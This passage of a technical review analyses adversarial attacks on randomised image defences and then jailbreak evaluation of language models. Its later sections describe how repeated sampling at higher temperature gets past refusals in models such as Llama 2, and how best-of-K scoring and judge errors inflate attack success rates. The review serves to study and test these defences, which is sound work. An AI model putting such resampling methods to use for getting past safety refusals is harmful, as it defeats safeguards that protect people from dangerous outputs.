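Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for weak attacks, which they call the gradient dilemma. Different purifications of the same picture may need different perturbations, so their average gradient may be a poor guide to attacking any of them. They prove that if the purifications fall into two groups whose best perturbations are far enough apart, attacking the average does worse than attacking one group alone. Averaged losses failed in a similar way on randomised ensembles, where the compromise perturbation fooled neither classifier.

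Their attack, DiffHammer, samples ten purifications at each step, estimates which of them share a weakness, and gives those most of the weight. To save time, it sends the combined gradient back through only one purification. DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy was 22.66% under DiffHammer, compared with 31.05% under PGD.

Kassis and colleagues doubt that the dilemma exists. They argue that correct gradients let an ordinary attack steer the whole purification process, so there is no fixed group of resistant purifications to avoid. They rebuilt DiffHammer and DiffAttack with corrected gradients and compared them with standard AutoAttack:

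| Attack | DiffPure, worst-of-10 | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst-of-10 | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |

They dismiss the differences in worst-of-10 accuracy as noise and judge the attacks by majority vote, where DiffHammer is no better on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. But DiffHammer's lead in the first column is 18 images out of 256, which seems a lot to put down to chance. One would also expect such an advantage, because a resubmitting attacker needs only some purifications to fail, and concentrating on those with a shared weakness helps with that. Winning a majority vote requires more than half to fail.

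The corrected gradients improved all three attacks, but not by the amounts the published comparison implies. Kassis and colleagues give Wang and colleagues' earlier PGD results as 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP, but Wang and colleagues report the reverse. The improvement over PGD was therefore about 14 points on DiffPure and 30 on GDMP, rather than 20 and 24.

In the same comparison by Kassis and colleagues, BPDA shows most clearly how much the scoring rule can change a result. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 32.81% by worst-of-10 and 72.27% by majority vote. The most common label was wrong on about 28% of the pictures, but over a long attack with ten copies per step, at least one label was wrong on about two thirds of them.

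Wang and colleagues also put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. One had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure added, its average accuracy fell to between 51.75% and 53.65%, depending on the attack, and its worst-of-10 accuracy was about 35%. A second classifier fell from 53.1% to about 50% on average and to between 32% and 36% in the worst of ten. The averages may be biased downwards, as explained above, but the worst-of-10 results show real harm from adding randomness to a deterministic classifier.

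### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion is an extreme form of guidance. It generates a new image from pure noise, using the incoming image only as a guide. MimicDiffusion reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with the two networks.

The label depends on the input only through the guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance terms cannot compute a meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored these terms and ran AutoAttack with 128 copies per step. Accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.3% when a single misclassification counted as a successful attack, and to 25.78% and 27.73% under majority vote.

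They do not give a single-draw result with the corrected gradient, but the majority vote puts an upper limit on it. When the correct label loses a vote, it has at most half of the 128 draws. On the smaller network, the correct label loses the vote for 74% of pictures, so its average chance of appearing on one draw is at most about 63%. At least 30 of the roughly 90 points lost are therefore due to the gradient and would have appeared even in a single-draw test.

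Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. It reduced the majority-vote accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to 3.13% or less on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### TARO, a defence that claims to survive

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, present a purifier that they tested against several of these attacks. TARO starts with the incoming picture and improves it over many rounds. In the simplest version, each round adds light noise to one copy and heavy noise to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy keeps more detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. The heavily noised copy loses more of both. TARO moves the picture towards the target

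u = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where u_f is the result from light noise, u_c is the result from heavy noise, and γ controls how much detail returns. Accuracy was best with γ around 1.5 against L∞ attacks, which exaggerates the difference between the two copies.

Under PGD with EOT, the version with three noise levels kept 88.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the version with two kept 88.27%, while DiffPure kept 51.25% in the same comparison. The attack used 20 steps, far fewer than Lee and Kim's 200, and approximated the gradient through the whole purification by a single step. Wesego and Rooshenas used 20 samples for the defence, so each answer appears to combine 20 purifications. If so, it is fairer to compare their results with majority-vote accuracy than with single-draw accuracy. They average their results over independent trials, which does not show how the defence would perform against resubmission.

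Their own stricter test suggests that the approximate gradient was too weak. When they ran AutoAttack on 128 images with gradients through the full purification, the two-level version's robust accuracy fell to 71.09%, 17 points below the main result. The standard error is only about four points, but the attack algorithm also changed, so the gradient may not explain the whole drop.

A hybrid version did much better, at 87.50%. It adds a second model, trained on adversarial examples, that estimates what perturbations usually look like. An earlier purifier with this kind of model but without TARO's multiple noise levels scored 85.54% in the same test. The test used only 128 pictures, too few to distinguish the two scores, so most of the protection may come from the added model.

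Wesego and Rooshenas also report 90.10% for the hybrid under the smooth-change attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to zero. They used 64 images and three trials. To check for blocked gradients, they removed an operation that keeps part of the calculation out of backpropagation, and the three-level version lost only about 1.5 points.

LM, an older purifier that also adjusts the picture over several rounds, did badly when Wang and colleagues attacked it with gradients through its optimisation process. Its average accuracy was 55.27% under BPDA, but fell to 17.99% under PGD and 16.15% under DiffHammer, with a worst-of-10 accuracy of 8.01% under DiffHammer. They tested LM without the diffusion-based classifier that its designers paired it with. Their attacks ran for up to 150 steps on 512 pictures, a much heavier test than TARO's 20-step PGD or its full-gradient check on 128 pictures.

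## Majority voting and fixed randomness as remedies

A defender can make resubmission less useful by answering with a majority vote over several draws, or by fixing the random draw so that a repeated input always gets the same answer.

### How a vote changes the odds

Majority voting pushes a defence towards always classifying a given picture correctly or always misclassifying it. Suppose each of K independent draws gives the wrong label with probability q, where K is odd and only one wrong label is possible. By the binomial formula, as K grows, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks towards 0 if q is below one half and grows towards 1 if q is above it. With K = 11, the vote is wrong about 7.8% of the time for a picture with q = 0.3 and about 75% of the time for one with q = 0.6.

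| q on one draw | Wrong vote (K = 11) | Wrong at least once in ten submissions: no vote | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 65% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 97% | 56% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 99% | 94% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each submission gets a new vote, so ten resubmissions of the picture with q = 0.3 still give the attacker about a 56% chance of at least one success against a vote of 11 draws. A vote of 101 draws reduces that chance to almost zero. At q = 0.4, ten resubmissions still give the attacker a 19% chance against 101 draws.

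How much a vote helps a whole system depends on how the failures are spread across inputs. The imaginary defences A, B and C all have an average robust accuracy of 80%. With a vote of 11, B's worst-of-10 accuracy rises from 10.7% to 89% because every input has q = 0.2. C's rises only from 50% to 53% because the inputs that can fail have q = 0.4. A's stays at 80%.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent outcomes, shows how many draws are enough. To keep the chance of any wrong vote in N submissions below δ, it is sufficient that

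K ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(½ − q)²)

For q = 0.3 and δ = 1%, this gives 87 draws for ten submissions and 231 for a million. The defender can therefore counter a very persistent attacker with fairly few extra draws, provided q is well below one half. For a million submissions, the defender needs about 3,700 draws at q = 0.45 and about 92,000 at q = 0.49.

An attacker who knows about the vote will try to push q above one half, where more draws help the attacker. Kassis and colleagues won at least one vote of ten on about 60% of pictures when they attacked DiffPure.

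### What the extra draws cost

A vote over K draws takes K times the computation of a single answer, though a graphics processor can run many draws at once. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a vote of 11 needs up to 1,100 calls to the denoising network. Smoothing takes less computation per draw, because each noisy copy needs only one pass through the classifier. Cohen and colleagues report 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet prediction from 100 copies.

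The system can stop as soon as the remaining draws cannot change the result. With q = 0.1, a vote of 11 usually ends after about seven draws. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls computing time the main weakness of smoothing and proposes a more general version of this idea for certification. It decides when to stop sampling by using confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. The saving is largest on easy pictures. An attacker can still force the system to use many draws by sending pictures on which two labels are nearly tied.

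### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

The mathematical guarantee in randomised smoothing applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which returns the most common label over all possible noise. Because g is deterministic, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same input.

If the most common label has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

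R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice testers set p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof asks which base classifier would suffer most from a given perturbation δ, among all those that give the label with probability p_A. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that classifier, the label keeps a share of at least

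Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the noisy copies, and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of an image and compute a lower confidence limit on p_A. This takes 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. The certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.1%, but that risk arises only once, when the tester computes it, so resubmission does not add to it.

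### How the error allowance adds up

The working system estimates g's prediction by classifying n noisy copies of the input. It runs a two-sided binomial test of whether the top two labels are equally likely, returns the leading label if the p-value is at most α, and otherwise abstains. With n = 100, α = 0.001 and only two labels receiving votes, the leader needs at least 67. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for each prediction, the probability of returning a label other than g's is at most α.

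Each submission can return a wrong label with probability up to α, so the chance of at least one wrong label over N independent submissions can be as high as 1 − (1 − α)^N. For α = 0.001, this bound is 9.5% after 100 submissions and 63% after 1,000.

Most pictures stay far below this ceiling, but an attacker can look for one that comes close. Suppose he finds a perturbation inside the certified radius that leaves the correct label only just ahead of a wrong one. Then g is still right, but the sampled system returns the wrong label about 0.04% of the time and abstains on more than 99.9% of queries. After 1,000 submissions, he has a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong label without breaking the certificate. A defender who counts abstentions would probably notice him.

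Abstention is also a problem in itself. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A perturbation nine tenths of that length could reduce the correct label's share to 59%, and with 100 copies the system would then abstain about 93% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct label keeps a clear lead.

Such a margin would also solve the resubmission problem. In the same example, each noisy copy has at least an 80% chance of receiving the correct label for any perturbation up to 0.74. The system then abstains about one time in a thousand. It returns a wrong label only if at least 67 of the 100 copies are wrong, and the probability of that is below one in 10²⁰.

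Without a margin, the defender can choose α to suit the attempt budget. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million submissions requires α = 10⁻⁸. This is 100,000 times stricter than α = 0.001, but for a given lead it requires only about three times as many noisy copies.

A similar issue arose when Jin and colleagues claimed to have found adversarial examples inside certified radii by exploiting rounding errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) replies that they seem to have accepted any wrong majority vote as an adversarial example, even though such a vote could be due to chance in the sampling. Refuting a certificate requires the wrong label to lead by a significant margin. This is the right test of a certificate, but an attacker who needs only one wrong answer can succeed by chance.

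### Lucas and colleagues' fixed-draw tests

Lucas and colleagues built fixed-draw versions of three defences and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using the original authors' code for each defence.

For smoothing, the fixed-draw and randomised versions had about the same robust accuracy once the vote included five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining several predictions near the original image, not from drawing new noise each time.

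The second defence uses an energy-based model, which can classify a picture and score how likely it is to belong to the training data. The defence adds noise to the incoming picture, then adjusts the picture step by step to improve its score. Lucas and colleagues compared the two versions at four perturbation sizes, with one, two and five noisy copies refined in parallel, and found almost no difference.

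On DiffPure, however, the fixed-draw version kept 67% accuracy under the PGD attack from AutoAttack, while the randomised version kept 88%. A version that cycled through two seeds kept 83%, and three seeds were enough to match the fully random version. Since 67% is about three quarters of 88%, they attribute most of DiffPure's robustness to its deterministic denoising.

### Lost robustness or a weak attack?

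The attack on the randomised version of DiffPure achieved almost nothing, since it left accuracy at 88%, close to the figure of about 90% that other teams report on unattacked pictures. The 21-point gap therefore doesn't show that fixing the seed makes DiffPure less robust. Lee and Kim later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% on fresh draws.

The results for the seed cycles also suggest that the attack was weak. An attacker facing two seeds could ignore the second and attack only the first. Accuracy would then be 67% on half the queries and about 90% on the rest, an average of about 78%, but the reported figure is 83%. With three seeds, the same crude attack would give about 82%, compared with a reported 88%. An attacker can average the gradient exactly over two or three known noise patterns, so the attack cannot have failed because there were too many possible draws.

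Even the 67% is probably much too high. An attacker who knows the draw can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because he can always use the same perturbation. If c is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, then

E_r[min_δ c(x + δ; r)] ≤ min_δ E_r[c(x + δ; r)]

The left side is the accuracy against the best attacker who knows the draw, averaged over seeds, and the right side is the accuracy against the best attacker who does not know it. Lee and Kim's 46.84% is therefore also an upper bound on the average fixed-draw accuracy, at least for their classifier.

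The weak results have several possible explanations. The published DiffPure code used the inaccurate adjoint gradients. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing the initial noise, but if the noise in the denoising stage still varied, their "deterministic" version was partly random. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AutoAttack's mode for random defences has a bug that overstates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. It is unclear whether Lucas and colleagues used that mode.

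So this experiment shows neither that fixing the seed costs 21 points nor that denoising provides three quarters of the robustness.

### Does randomness cause the robustness?

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness is not the source of robustness in any of the three defences. Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for diffusion purification, which they say resists attack mainly through randomness. They used a purifier like DiffPure with a smaller denoising network, and varied what the attacker knew:

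| The attacker knows the model and | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Knowing only one of the two kinds of noise helps the attacker much less than knowing both. This confirms that a tester has to fix the noise in both stages to remove the randomness. The classifier alone scores 0% under attack, so the purifier with known noise still provides some protection.

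(The same experiments also affect an earlier comparison. Kassis and colleagues list 62.11% as Liu and colleagues' one-draw result for DiffPure. In the original results, that figure belongs to a version whose diffusion model Liu and colleagues had retrained on adversarial examples, and plain DiffPure scored 55.96%. The improvement that Kassis and colleagues credit to better gradients therefore shrinks from 14 points to 8.)

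Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar drop. Their purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT and 23.7% when they fixed the noise for both attack and test. They call the last figure the genuine robustness and attribute the higher accuracy in the other tests to gradient masking caused by randomness.

The two teams therefore measured the same kind of gap but interpret it differently. Part of the gap certainly came from weak attacks. On the purifier in the table, Liu and colleagues measured 60.25% accuracy with one draw per gradient and 47.27% with ten. Accuracy fell to 41.02% with 20 draws per gradient and 200 steps instead of 20. This was the strongest attack on fresh draws, and accuracy was still 24 points higher than under the attack with known noise.

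Gradient masking need not account for the whole remainder. When no single perturbation fools every draw, as in the theoretical argument for randomised ensembles, an attacker who doesn't know the next draw is less successful than one who knows it, however accurate the gradients are.

Liu and Wei compare the directions of perturbations to support their view. Perturbations made for two different noise settings had an average correlation of only 0.08, and one made with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the perturbation for the actual test noise. They conclude that EOT works like a transfer attack, optimised against one model and tried on another. That description is fair, but the low correlation doesn't show that EOT is a poor attack, because the best perturbation for an unknown draw may look quite different from the best one for a known draw.

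Liu and colleagues tried to show that no single direction works for all draws. They averaged the gradient over 128 known noise settings, took one step in that direction and found that the loss rose much less than when they attacked a single known setting. This suggests that the draws share no easily found weakness. But a single step on 128 pictures cannot rule out a perturbation that hundreds of steps might find, so it remains unclear how much unpredictability really helps.

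Whatever that benefit is, it mainly protects against a single attempt. The 30-point gap between 16.80% and 47.27% therefore represents much less protection than it appears to when a system allows retries.

The disagreement about smoothing is easier to resolve. Liu and colleagues point out that a smoothed classifier averages over many noise patterns, while DiffPure uses one. Averaging can smooth the loss around an image, and a fixed set of noise patterns provides the same averaging as a new set, but a single fixed purification provides none. This would explain why fixing the seed made no difference to smoothing in Lucas and colleagues' test, and why fixing all the noise makes diffusion purification so much weaker.

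### Why a purifier with fixed noise still resists some attacks

Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean original. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Nie and colleagues had thought that purification brought the image closer.

The purifier brings attacked versions of a picture closer to one another if the noise is the same. Liu and Wei took pictures scattered around an original, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purification with fixed noise reduced the average distance to 0.24, while varying noise increased it to 3.28.

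They measured this with the compression rate, which is the distance between two nearby pictures after purification divided by the distance before. At a rate of 0.25, a quarter of the perturbation reaches the classifier. To predict robust accuracy, they measured how large a perturbation the classifier could tolerate without the purifier, then checked how many pictures it would still classify correctly under the compressed attack.

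| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start and during denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Noise during denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise at the start only | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions need no gradients through the purifier, so the close match is good evidence that the remaining robustness is real. The match also supports a weaker version of Lucas and colleagues' claim. Deterministic denoising protects some pictures, but far fewer than their 67% suggests.

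### Searching a small slice of the input space

A fixed-draw version is also easier to test, because each point in the input space has one definite label. Lucas and colleagues use this in their subspace grid-sweep method. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, too many to search exhaustively, so they choose between one and six directions and test a regular grid of points along them within the perturbation limit. The grid has 1,001 points in one dimension and up to 9⁶ (about 530,000) in six. They then test the same number of random points and run PGD within the same subspace. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

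They tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, the deterministic defence on which PGD had needed many restarts. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found. An image counts as vulnerable if any method succeeded on it.

| Classifier | Grid | Random points | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 91% |

PGD did worse as the slice gained dimensions. Against the defended network, it found 96% of vulnerable images in a one-dimensional slice but 83% in a six-dimensional slice, where the grid found them all.

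A grid-sweep can't identify an adversarial region in a randomised defence from wrong labels alone, because some occur by chance. If every point in the slice has q = 0.1%, a grid of 530,000 points will produce about 530 wrong labels. Fixing the draw avoids this problem, but Lucas and colleagues did not report a grid-sweep on the fixed-draw versions of their three randomised defences. Even a sweep that found no wrong labels would prove little, since a six-dimensional slice covers almost none of the space around a picture.

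### What a fixed seed gives up

Lucas and colleagues concede that fixing the noise invalidates the smoothing certificate, which guarantees a prediction only if the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the noise can choose an image to suit it, and the system is then an ordinary deterministic network with its own adversarial examples. In their tests, PGD did no better against known noise than against fresh noise once the vote included five copies. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack and cannot replace the guarantee.

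A secret seed helps only until an attacker learns it. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that ordinary generators compute every number from the seed. An attacker who learns the seed or the generator's internal state can therefore predict even draws that are meant to be fresh. They also show that an attacker who tampers with the generator, changing only one bit in every 64, can make smoothing misstate its confidence by a factor of up to 81. A standard suite of randomness tests did not detect the tampering.

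A defender could instead compute the seed from the picture and a secret key. An exact copy would then get the same answer, while each new picture would get its own noise. But an attacker can get around this with near-copies, just as they can get around a ban on exact repeats, because each near-copy counts as a new picture. The per-query error allowance adds up over these near-copies just as it does over exact repeats sent to a fully random system.

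If all pictures share one seed, an attacker gains much less from submitting near-copies. Liu and Wei found that the changes purification made to slightly different pictures had an average correlation of 0.93 when the noise was the same, but the changes to the same picture had an average correlation of only 0.22 when the noise differed. With a shared seed, a near-copy therefore usually gets almost the same treatment as the original. The defender has to choose between a shared seed, which an attacker may be able to learn and optimise against, and a seed for each picture, which stops only exact repeats.

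Fixing the draw may also help black-box attackers. Many of their attacks compare the outputs for slightly different pictures, and Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness has proved effective against such attacks.

If a system returns only labels and an attacker needs just one success, this protection matters less. He would need about 7,500 queries on each picture to distinguish q = 0.10 from q = 0.11 with reasonable confidence, and by then the first picture alone would have fooled the system about 750 times. Randomness hinders him more if he needs an input that works nearly every time, or if q is practically zero at his starting point and the system also returns confidence scores.

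The same effect makes randomised defences harder to evaluate, because testers use black-box attacks to check for misleading gradients. Lucas and colleagues suggest running such an attack on both the randomised and fixed-draw versions of a defence. If it succeeds much more often on the fixed-draw version, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness.

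## Language models: asking the same question many times

Anyone who gets a refusal from a language model can send the same prompt again and may get a different answer. How often the answer changes depends partly on the sampling temperature.

### What temperature does

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The sampler turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

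where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, and a high one evens out the probabilities. At T = 0 the formula breaks down, and by convention the sampler always takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding.

Suppose an answer can begin in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to help, and the refusal has a 99% chance at T = 1. At other temperatures the odds of 99 to 1 become 99^(1/T) to 1, so the chance of a helpful start is 0.01% at T = 0.5, 0.3% at T = 0.8 and 9% at T = 2. Greedy decoding would give a refusal every time. A tester who asks once at T = 1 has a 99% chance of seeing a refusal too, but asking 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one helpful start. Real answers involve hundreds of choices, and a model can switch between refusing and helping after its first few words, so q will not follow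 this formula exactly.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the variation by giving 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
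|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The label changed at least once across all 20 responses for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help, and counting partial help as refusal lowers the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because it is less obvious that a model should refuse them.

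The first row would be all zeros if greedy decoding always gave the same answer and the judge always gave the same label. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 produced identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%. He suspects that small rounding differences on the graphics processors cause the variation. Chouldechova and colleagues also saw answers change under a setting that should have been greedy. Setting the temperature to zero therefore only roughly fixes the draw. A test at zero also gives little idea of how the model behaves at the temperature people use.

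Larsen reports that a single response from Llama 3.1 at T = 1 matches the majority label of five responses for about 90% of requests. This is a reasonable check on whether one answer is typical, but it doesn't show whether repeated attempts will succeed. If the model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", yet someone who keeps asking will usually get through within 20 tries.

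He also estimates that an attacker needs a median of two queries to get a first compliant answer. The estimate covers only the 454 combinations of model and request, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. A request with q = 1% has an 82% chance of producing no compliant answer in 20 responses, so most requests like it would be missing from the estimate.

### One response or the best of many

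A one-shot attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which a single response succeeds. It estimates the average q. A best-of-K ASR is the share for which at least one of K responses succeeds. It therefore equals 100% minus worst-of-K robust accuracy and cannot fall as K increases.

Papers call both of these numbers "attack success rate", and even more specific names can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) use "Top-1" in two senses. One paper uses it for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, and another uses it for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. If an attack has 50 versions and each works on a different 2% of the requests, it scores 100% by the first definition and 2% by the second.

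Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The first attack, which scored 31%, changed the request over 500 steps, and the testers scored one response to the final version. The second, which scored 89%, left the request unchanged and collected eight responses under each of 49 sampler settings, or 392 in all. A separate model then picked the most promising response for the judge to score.

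With q = 1%, a request has a 1% chance of success under the first test and a 98% chance under the second. The published scores therefore do not show that the second attack is more effective. If the testers had taken 392 responses to each final version from the first attack, its score could have been anywhere from 31% to nearly 100%, depending on how q varied across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which the first attack also gets 392 chances, using the versions it produced along the way.

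Huang and colleagues changed the sampler setting and repeated the request in the same experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two effects by collecting 49 responses under every setting. On Llama 2 13B, only the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature, so they conclude that the high scores came from combining a random sampler with many attempts, not from settings that make the model more likely to comply on any one try. The 7B result is less clear-cut because that model's one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

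Resampling alone can match most of the more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a baseline of one response to the unchanged request. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline had a success rate of 31%, while the best jailbreak reached 88% and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on the same 160 requests with 50 responses each at a temperature of 2.0, and its success rate rose to 83%.

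This comparison is only approximate, because the two teams used different judges. The 83% is also a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, because many of the requests are not really harmful. Some are ordinary questions about legal adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly break the provider's rules, seven would be borderline and two would be fine. The 83% is still a useful baseline, since the 17 jailbreaks had the same easy requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which makes small random changes to the request between attempts, as a stronger baseline.

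The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another open model. One scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the other scored 32% with one. When both had up to five responses, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. In the second comparison, the first attack also used only one of its five starting points, so the number of responses may explain only part of its fall.

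### One hundred answers to each request

Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with the wording unchanged and collected 100 responses to each. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They used three automatic judges:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
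- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score. A separate scoring model first picks which of the 100 responses to classify.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, follows written criteria. It gives a refusal zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are.

| Judge | One response per request | Best of 100 |
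|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | Not reported | About 42% |

All three judges agree that the model refused every request in the one-response test. That result is compatible with quite a high success rate over 100 responses. If each response had a q = 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but one response to each of the 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

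The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Keyword matching does not distinguish such text from useful help, and checking 100 responses per request makes at least one error more likely.

The manual review is the best evidence that some of the successes were real, and the reviewer largely agreed with Qwen3 on the cases it had marked as successes. But the review was informal and used no written criteria. The gap between 42% and 50% is only four requests. It is also unclear whether Qwen3 scored all 100 responses or only the one picked by the separate scoring model. If it scored only that one, its 50% may miss some real successes.

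Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, which they call "probabilistic suppression". They do not establish how many of the extra successes are real and how many are incoherent responses that a judge wrongly counted as successes. Their results at least show that, for this model, a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that it will refuse on the next hundred.

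Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the versions in these experiments have only 7 or 13 billion parameters. The experiments show how much the results can depend on the number of attempts and the choice of judge, but not how often current frontier models would fail.

### Are three responses enough?

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested even smaller models, including distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They sampled one to five responses per prompt and used simple rules to detect refusals and harmful content. The measured success rate rose with each increase in the number of responses, with the largest gains coming early. Luo and Gowda conclude that about three responses reveal most of the vulnerability observable in practice.

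The experiment does not support that conclusion well, because a test that stops at five responses does not measure how often the next 95 would succeed. Gains always shrink as K grows, because requests with a high q succeed early and cannot be counted again, while requests with a low q rarely succeed in the first few responses. If q = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 3% after three responses, 5% after five and 63% after 100, so a test of three responses would miss nearly all the risk from someone with 100 attempts.

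The counts were also very small. With three responses per prompt, the rules found 16 successes for distilgpt2 and four for Gemma, the hardest model to break. One more success would have raised Gemma's rate by a quarter. Three responses may be enough to find requests that a model often answers, but not those it rarely answers.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge's false positives accumulate over many responses, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A model that never gave harmful help would then have a best-of-100 ASR of 63%. Nguyen and colleagues give a figure of 39.5% for 50 responses.

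| False positives per response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | 100% |

The table assumes that the judge has the same error rate on every request, which is the worst case for a given average. In practice, a judge may be wrong much more often on some requests than on others. A judge that is always wrong on 1% of requests and never on the rest would add false successes on only 1% of requests, however many responses the tester collects. An average error rate of 1% can therefore produce false successes on anywhere from 1% to 63% of requests when the tester collects 100 responses to each.

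The problem is worst for models that rarely fail. Suppose q is 0.1% for every request, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of failed ones. More than nine in ten of the responses it flags would be false alarms. Over 100 responses per request, the tester would report a success rate of about 67%, when the true rate is 9.5%.

False negatives do much less damage, because a judge that misses one real success may catch the next. If q is 20% and the judge misses half the successes, it reports a one-shot rate of 10%, but it still almost always finds at least one success in 100 responses.

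A judge's errors may also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs. Repetition can widen such a gap. If two models never give harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's, their measured best-of-100 rates will be 39% and 63%.

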